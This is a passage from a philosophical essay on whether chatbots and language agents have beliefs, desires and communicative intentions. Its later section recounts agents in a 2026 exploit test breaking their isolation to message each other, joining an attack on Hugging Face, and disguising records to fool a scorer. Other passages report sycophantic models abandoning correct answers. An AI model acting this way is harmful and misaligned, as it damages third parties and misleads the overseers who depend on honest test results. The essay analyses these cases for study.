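They then tested the formula on cases they hadn't used to fit it. They estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by *concordance*, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model answered them differently. Guessing would score 0.5. The strongest models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, though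 their answers still varied weakly and noisily with *z* in the expected direction.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three kinds of instruction and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three domains. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but lost more accuracy for weaker ones. Adding a second number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions, as it should have if a model had been relying on one estimate when it stated probabilities and an unrelated one when it placed bets.

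For the best models, using a single stated probability to predict what a model would do gave over 90 per cent of the improvement over chance that came from using all of the model's other answers. A single stated probability predicted what weak models would do much less accurately.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model's decisions reflected information about the true answer that *z* left out. For example, a model might say that each of several patients was unlikely to be ill but tend to recommend screening for those who were. They found little of this in the strongest models.

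These results cover only yes-or-no unknowns and single decisions, so they don't show whether ascribing beliefs to a model would help us predict what it does over a long task. Smolin and Wilder also say they are testing whether it is *useful* to ascribe beliefs to models, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

A hospital's risk calculator works out a patient's risk from their profile, and its users could have it recommend screening whenever the risk is above some threshold. One number would then predict all its answers perfectly, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. Dennett could reply that we don't need the intentional stance to predict what the calculator will do, because we can use its formula, whereas nobody has a usable formula for a large language model. He could add that the calculator, unlike a language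 model, can't answer questions on other subjects. This reply seems good enough for an interpretationist, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a belief has to be a particular kind of internal state.

### Incoherent answers

Other researchers have found that models are inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder cite Zhu and Griffiths (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated probabilities broke the rules of probability. They also cite Pal and colleagues (2025), who found that models' actions don't match their stated confidence. For example, a model that gives an event a 60 per cent probability should accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, since the bet gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. If the model refuses, it is hard to tell how confident it is.

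Smolin and Wilder point out that people are inconsistent in similar ways. The weaker language models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction, while the strongest models largely avoided this. Even a weak model might have a fairly stable view of which patients are more likely to be ill but be bad at turning it into numbers, just as someone can often see which of two people is taller without being able to guess their heights.

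This is a reasonable reply to the finding about actions, but it doesn't deal with the rules of probability, because each case has only one unknown. The Werewolf games could provide a better test. In one transcript, a player who knows he isn't a werewolf is trying to work out which two of the six other surviving players are werewolves. His probabilities for those six should add up to 2. A model could answer all 16 questions about one player consistently and still give the six players probabilities that add up to 3.

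Interpretationists have to care about whether a language model is coherent, because they assume that the system they are interpreting is rational. But they can't require perfect coherence, because then people wouldn't have beliefs either. Davidson's subjects at first made circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and he still thought they had preferences.

Millière and Buckner describe a more basic objection from Keeling and Street (2025), who think that all the main ways of measuring a model's confidence are unreliable. The number a model states depends partly on chance, and how often it repeats an answer depends on settings the user controls. The probability it assigns to the next word is not the same as its confidence in a proposition. Smolin and Wilder's results partly answer the first point, at least for strong models, since a number that was mostly noise wouldn't predict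 so many other answers. Their results don't help with the second, because they kept the randomness setting the same throughout.

### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that we can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. It produces only text, and we can't pay it when it wins a bet. On the other hand, researchers can examine and alter everything that happens inside it, which they can't do with people. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false and helps to determine the output. They accept that many theories of belief don't require one. They set four requirements, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

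- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about things we would expect the model to know.
- *Coherence*: it fits together logically and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or anything else.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, in producing its output.

An earlier study by Herrmann and Levinstein shows that accuracy isn't enough. Researchers often use a *probe*, a separate program that classifies a sentence as true or false using only a model's internal activity as it processes the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built probes that did this well for sentences like "Paris is the capital of France." When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even if the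 probes had some training on other negated sentences. So the probes hadn't found a general representation of truth. They might have found something that usually goes with truth in simple sentences, such as being easy to confirm online.

Researchers have to alter a model's internal state and observe its output to test whether the model uses that state. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model should recommend an umbrella, rather than a newspaper or an apple, to someone going out in the rain. If researchers change its internal state so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. They admit that this is hard to test more generally, because nobody knows enough about how a model gets from its beliefs to its output.

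In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. According to Millière and Buckner, however, Goldstein and Levinstein think it debatable whether these representations are full-fledged beliefs, partly because models' outputs vary so much with the prompt. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this reason for doubt for the strongest models.

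Researchers could also combine the two approaches by looking for an internal state that varies with Smolin and Wilder's *z*, altering it, and checking whether all 16 answers about the patient shift together. If the answers did, a representationalist would have much better evidence that the model had a belief about the patient, and not just that it was useful to treat the model as having one.

### Which thing has the belief

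If ChatGPT says in one conversation that Balzac got married in Berdychiv and in another that he got married in Paris, it isn't obvious whether one believer has contradicted itself or two believers disagree. Beckmann and Butlin report that in 2025 David Chalmers considered several candidates for the believer. He rejected the trained model because it is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He also rejected the hardware, because successive parts of one conversation might run on machines in New York, Texas and California, and each machine may be handling many other conversations.

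In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation thread. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to it, terms that leave open whether it has beliefs and desires in the way people do.

On Chalmers's view, the same entity can continue even if a different model takes over partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because a model carries forward more than the words of the conversation. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal state representing "rabbit" appeared before it had written the first word. It then wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received those words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might have ended the line with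 "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that switching models probably replaces one mind with another.

Beckmann and Butlin support this with a small experiment. During a long conversation, the model Qwen 3 32B had come to talk as if it were conscious. They altered the internal record of its earlier replies without changing any of the words. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered version called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that what a model says about itself depends partly on internal states that a reader couldn't recover from the transcript alone.

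A third possibility is that the believer is a *persona*, a stable character that a model adopts. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it express hostile views about unrelated subjects, as if it had taken on a different character. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a finding by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) that the internal direction marking claims as true or false depends on which persona is active. A change of persona might then replace one believer with another mid-conversation, or a single persona might be the same believer in many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin take both ideas seriously but don't settle on either.

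One difficulty is that the new persona still has access to everything that happened under the old one. We normally think that Phineas Gage, a railway worker, was the same man after an iron rod went through his head, even though his character changed so much that people said he was "no longer Gage".

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers also tended to predict each other better when they followed the same reasoning, but they still predicted each other somewhat when they didn't. This suggests that some of what a model believes comes from its training and some from the particular conversation. It therefore seems best to interpret a chatbot's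 remark by asking what it believes in that conversation, while expecting it to believe many of the same things in others.

### From what it says to what it believes

Even if a chatbot has beliefs, we can't assume that it believes whatever it says. When a teacher says "some", her colleague can infer what she believes only by assuming something about what she wants. The same is true of a plain statement:

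1. The chatbot has said that p.
2. It aims to say only what it believes.
3. So it believes that p.

Without line 2, the conclusion doesn't follow. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that having more true beliefs will help both a system that wants to tell the truth and one that wants to deceive, but the two will behave quite differently.

Line 2 is sometimes plainly false. Frankish thinks chatbots are playing a sort of game in which they normally have to be truthful, but a user can change the rules by asking for a story. Asking a chatbot to play a character has a similar effect. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), who found that models could convincingly play historical figures while their internal representations of truth stayed largely the same. So a chatbot playing Charles Darwin may say something it represents as false.

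Smolin and Wilder found that one probability stated by a strong model is a good guide to its other answers, but their questions gave the models no obvious reason to misstate their probabilities. The finding may not hold when, for instance, a worried patient clearly hopes to hear that he is well. Repeating the experiment with such users would be worthwhile.

When ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays, it may have been trying to tell the truth and falsely believed that it was reading them. Or it may have been trying to please her, in which case its reply is no evidence that it believed this. She could have found out that it hadn't read an essay by asking for the last line. But to know whether it was mistaken or insincere, she would also have needed to know what it wanted, if it wanted anything.

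## Whether language models have desires, including a desire to communicate

Frankish would say that ChatGPT wanted neither to inform Guinzburg nor to please her, although he is happy to credit it with millions of beliefs. His argument runs as follows:

1. We can predict a chatbot's answers only by treating it as something that has beliefs and says things in the light of them, as in the conversation about Balzac's wedding.
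2. Beliefs alone don't produce action. Someone who believes she is in mortal danger won't do anything about it unless she wants to live. So if a chatbot says things for a reason, it must want something.
3. We should ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs.
4. A chatbot has no needs that communicating would serve. It doesn't have to keep itself alive, reproduce, or get on with others.
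5. So we shouldn't ascribe to it a desire to inform, advise or comfort anybody.
6. The simplest desire that would still explain what it says is a desire to play a certain game.

Without line 6, Frankish would have to either give up explaining what chatbots do in terms of beliefs and desires, which works well, or credit them with a desire to communicate, though he sees no grounds for it.

Frankish calls the game the *chat game*. It has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to reply with text cooperative by human standards. The rules are roughly Grice's maxims, but a user can change them for a session. Asking for answers in verse, for example, alters the maxim of manner. On this view, ChatGPT said that Balzac got married in Berdychiv because it wanted to play and believed that this was a good move, and it wasn't telling Frankish anything. He describes chatbots as "cognitively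 rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and only one basic desire.

### Wanting without needing

Line 3 comes from Dennett, and it works well for a thirsty animal near a pond. But Frankish doesn't apply it consistently. He thinks a chess computer wants to play chess, though it has no needs either, and he repeats Dennett's suggestion that we can usefully treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something in a certain state. The chat game doesn't meet any need of the chatbot's, so if line 3 rules out a desire to inform people, it also rules out a desire to play the chat game.

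People also want many things they don't need, such as to finish a crossword. Frankish could say that evolution gave us general tendencies that met our ancestors' needs, and that wanting to finish a crossword is a by-product. But then the process that shaped the system is what matters, and developers shaped chatbots by rewarding answers that people found helpful. So it is at least as natural to guess that chatbots want to help as that they want to play.

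Frankish's better argument for line 6 is that we shouldn't ascribe more than we need for prediction. He claims that ascribing the desire to play the chat game gives us all the predictive power we can get. Flattery is a problem for this claim. Stone and Stojnić cite work by Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that many chatbots gave more positive feedback on things the user was invested in, and often abandoned correct answers when the user challenged them. We could have predicted this by supposing that chatbots want approval, but not by supposing that they want to follow Grice's maxims, one of which is not to say what you believe is false.

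In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) describes a similar case, in which he asked Gemini and ChatGPT to multiply two large numbers and then disputed their answers. Gemini always conceded that he was right, even when he clearly wasn't, while ChatGPT offered to recompute every time. Piwek accepts that training and prompts may give chatbots goals of some kind, but he thinks a real speaker cares about her contribution and how others assess it, and that neither chatbot behaved like one. However, Gemini's replies could also come from a speaker who cares only about how others assess her. The test was informal and used 2024 models, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

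Refusals don't fit the chat game very well either, because a chatbot that refuses a request isn't being cooperative in the ordinary sense. Daily Nous (2025) quotes Anthropic's assessment of its Claude 4 models, which reported that Claude consistently avoided activities that could contribute to real-world harm. Frankish could add a rule against helping with harmful projects, but if he adds a rule for every pattern he finds, the chat game stops being a simpler explanation than desires. We could also redescribe any person's desires as the rules of a game she wants to play.

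On the other hand, a chatbot's stated preferences may have little influence on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between preferences and behaviour in a range of recent models, though not the latest frontier ones. If a model says it prefers something but makes no effort to get it, the stated preference looks more like a move in a conversation than a desire, as Frankish would expect.

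### Choosing between interpretations

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025) takes an interpretationist approach to the question. Interpretationists can compare whole packages of beliefs and desires and choose the one that makes the best sense of what the chatbot does. The chatbot might want to predict the next word, play the chat game, help its users, or please them.

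Frankish gives a good reason for rejecting the idea that ChatGPT wants to predict words. To predict what it would say about Balzac on that assumption, we would have to ascribe to it very detailed beliefs about which words follow which, and we might as well study how its designers trained it instead.

It is harder to choose between the others. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a test of intention from Ward and colleagues (2024). Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it behaves differently when that outcome is already guaranteed. Suppose a user tells GPT-4 that she is having a heart attack, and it tells her to call an ambulance. If it changes its advice when she says that an ambulance is already on its way, it intended to get her to call one. Cohen and Perrault's planning program worked on the same principle when it left out unnecessary requests.

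This test can show that GPT-4 wasn't just producing the words that usually follow "heart attack". But it can't show that GPT-4 wanted to help, because someone playing the chat game would also change the advice, since telling the user to call an ambulance that is already coming would be irrelevant. Under Grice's maxims, speakers should say whatever the purpose of the conversation requires, so anyone who plays the chat game well will talk very much like somebody who shares the user's purposes. As long as a chatbot only answers questions, it will be hard to tell whether it wants to help or only wants to say what a helpful person would say.

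Some critics would object to the whole comparison. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), training on human ratings teaches a model to behave *as if* it had preferences, without creating any internal states that resemble desires. An interpretationist can reply that anything that reliably behaves as if it had a preference, in enough different situations, has that preference. A representationalist can't say this, but she can ask for evidence about what is inside the model. Pointing out that the model contains only numbers isn't enough, because the numbers inside the Othello model represented the board.

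### Three reasons for denying communicative intentions

Stone and Stojnić have three main reasons for denying that chatbots intend to communicate, all of which concern how developers train them.

**Training rewards texts.** To communicate, a speaker must aim to get some proposition across. But developers train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a program that scores possible replies by how much people would like them. This program may not consistently score replies that convey one proposition above replies that convey another. It may just give higher scores to certain words. Suppose a user asks whether the capital of Spain is Madrid or Barcelona, and adds that he thinks it is Barcelona. Stone and Stojnić imagine a sycophantic system that would answer, "Yes, it's Madrid," because it favors the word "yes" whether or not it is agreeing with him.

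The best reply is that a system needn't want what it was rewarded for. Our ancestors were selected for having surviving children, not for conveying propositions, but Barb still wants Alan to know that she isn't coming. People also rate answers largely by what they convey. "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" is a bad answer however a chatbot phrases it, so a system that keeps track of content should usually score better than one that only favors certain words. Stone and Stojnić are right that the reward model doesn't guarantee this, but that only leaves open whether a chatbot aims to convey propositions.

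An intention involves commitment, so someone who has formed one may pass over a better option. Stone and Stojnić say that chatbots instead choose whatever comes closest to maximising reward, and they doubt that this involves commitment to any particular outcome.

However, most of the optimising happens during training. A finished chatbot produces one token after another, normally without scoring every possible reply and picking the best. It may still settle on something early and work towards it, as Claude did with its rhyme on "rabbit". That small plan concerned a rhyme rather than a reader, and nobody has shown that Claude would have stuck to it if a better rhyme had turned up. But it shows that training by reward is compatible with some planning. Anyone who follows Armstrong in requiring only an objective for speaker meaning can also do without commitment to a plan.

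The reward model reflects what a large group of paid raters liked, not what the present user thinks, so a reply can score well even if the user doesn't understand or believe it. Grice also requires the speaker to rely on the hearer recognising her intention, and Stone and Stojnić ask what that would even mean for a system that chooses texts by their scores.

The first part of this has a fairly good answer. Barb learned to talk from people other than Alan, but she can still use what she learned to tell him something. Similarly, a chatbot can learn from thousands of raters that good answers depend on who is asking, and apply this to a user who has just said she is a vegetarian.

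It is harder to tell whether a chatbot intends users to recognise its intentions. When it says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, it could intend the user to believe this without considering whether he recognises that intention. But to hint that a museum is bad for children, it would need to expect the parent to work out what it meant. Models have done poorly on several tests that require them to work out what somebody knows and then act on it. A chatbot that noticed when a parent had missed its hint, and tried again more plainly, would be better evidence of such an intention, although a good player of the chat game would do that too.

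### Systems that act

Frankish considers the objection that if a single desire to play the chat game explains everything a chatbot says, we could explain human conversation the same way. He replies that we might have to if people only talked. But people also act in ways that fit what they say, and we need to ascribe many more desires to make sense of both. His argument that chatbots have only one desire therefore depends on their producing nothing but text.

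*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses *language agents*, which combine a language model with a program that lets it observe, remember and plan. Its main examples are the inhabitants of the simulated town built by Park and colleagues. Each agent has a file of English sentences describing its goals and observations. The program picks the important and relevant ones and gives them to the model, which writes a plan for the day and revises it as things happen.

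One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited people throughout the town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it would be very hard to explain these conversations without mentioning the party. That is enough for an interpretationist to ascribe a desire to plan it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a representationalist should agree, because the sentence about the party in the agent's description has content, affects what the agent does, and plays the role of a desire in everyday psychology.

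A critic might say that the agent is only a puppet, since somebody else wrote its goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that puppets don't have desires, because each movement depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about it. But whoever wrote the goal of having a party didn't decide whom the agent would invite or what it would ask them. A better version of the objection is that the language model is the puppeteer, working out what a character with this goal would do, as a novelist might. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex, so they can reply that the model is part of the agent. This seems reasonable, though it means the desire belongs to the whole system. They doubt that a language model by itself has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

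Stone and Stojnić don't think additions like these help. In their view, the additions only restrict the model's choices, and the same reward model still determines which text it prefers. But they had said that chatbots lacked a plan that restricts later choices, and the agent's plan for the party is such a plan, even if the restriction comes from a file outside the model.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

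The agents in the simulated town ran on GPT-3.5, and people gave them explicit goals. In a much more recent case, investigators had to infer a motive. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents weren't supposed to have any contact with each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

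The attack fits several combinations of belief and desire, as Barb's picking up an umbrella does. The agents might have wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, or to learn how the automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks, and many were confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. But they believed the scorer would read a record of what they had done and fail anyone who hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. They wanted to pass, so they looked for a way to fool it.

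The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags. Someone who knew how the scorer worked but ignored what the agents believed would have expected them to submit the flags and stop. To explain why they carried on, we have to ascribe to them a false belief, as we do to Sally in the false-belief test, and a desire to pass, or at least something that plays the same role. This is better evidence than Frankish got from asking ChatGPT about Balzac, because ChatGPT's belief about the wedding was true and the agents did far more than talk.

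METR could also read the agents' written reasoning. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn about the scorer. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and getting shared equipment or passwords. As Davidson pointed out, having a reason is different from acting on it, and what a model writes may not reveal what made it act. We could test the motive in Ward's way, by telling new agents that the scorer checks only the flag and seeing whether they lose interest in how it works. METR couldn't try this on the main model involved because it had no access to it.

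There are other reasons for caution. The records were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The main model studied was an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", so the agents being studied may have wanted to pass more strongly than an ordinary chatbot wants anything.

The messages the agents exchanged are especially relevant to whether such systems can want to communicate. Agents asked each other for technical details. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks, since they thought the scorer would penalize them for it. Frankish asks what need a language model could satisfy by communicating. An agent that can't finish its task alone can benefit from what others know, so it has a reason to ask them and to stay on good terms with them.

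Frankish could say that these agents were merely playing a different game, in which the aim is to get a pass from the scorer. The desire for a pass may well be the only basic desire we need to ascribe to most of them. But he already allows that a player has further desires that serve its desire to play. In this game, telling another agent something can be a way of winning, so an agent can want to inform others as a means to that, just as people often want to inform each other only as a means to something else.

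Some agents also ran experiments that put their own chance of passing at risk, so that the others could learn from the results. METR thinks the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". The volunteers often had very little to give up, because the agents who recruited them often looked for ones that were running out of time, and told at least one that it had nothing to lose. But an agent that only wanted to pass its own task would still have had no reason to volunteer, so METR's explanation is plausible.

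The agents tried to fool the scorer by making the records look as though they had found the flag legitimately. This wasn't communication in Grice's sense, because it would have failed if the scorer had recognised what they were doing. They were like the man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

### Desires and wellbeing

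Whether these systems have desires may also affect how we ought to treat them. According to *desire-satisfaction* theories of wellbeing, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If so, a language agent with desires can fare well or badly, which would give us a moral reason to consider its interests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it needn't be conscious to have wellbeing, since a person's desires can come true while she is unconscious, and she may say when she wakes that her life has improved. But on some theories, wanting something partly involves being disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system that can't feel pleasure can't want anything. Chris Heathwood also argues that people benefit from getting what genuinely attracts them rather than whatever they are merely disposed to pursue. The agents' behaviour is good evidence that they were disposed to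 pursue a passing score, but much weaker evidence that it attracted them in Heathwood's sense.
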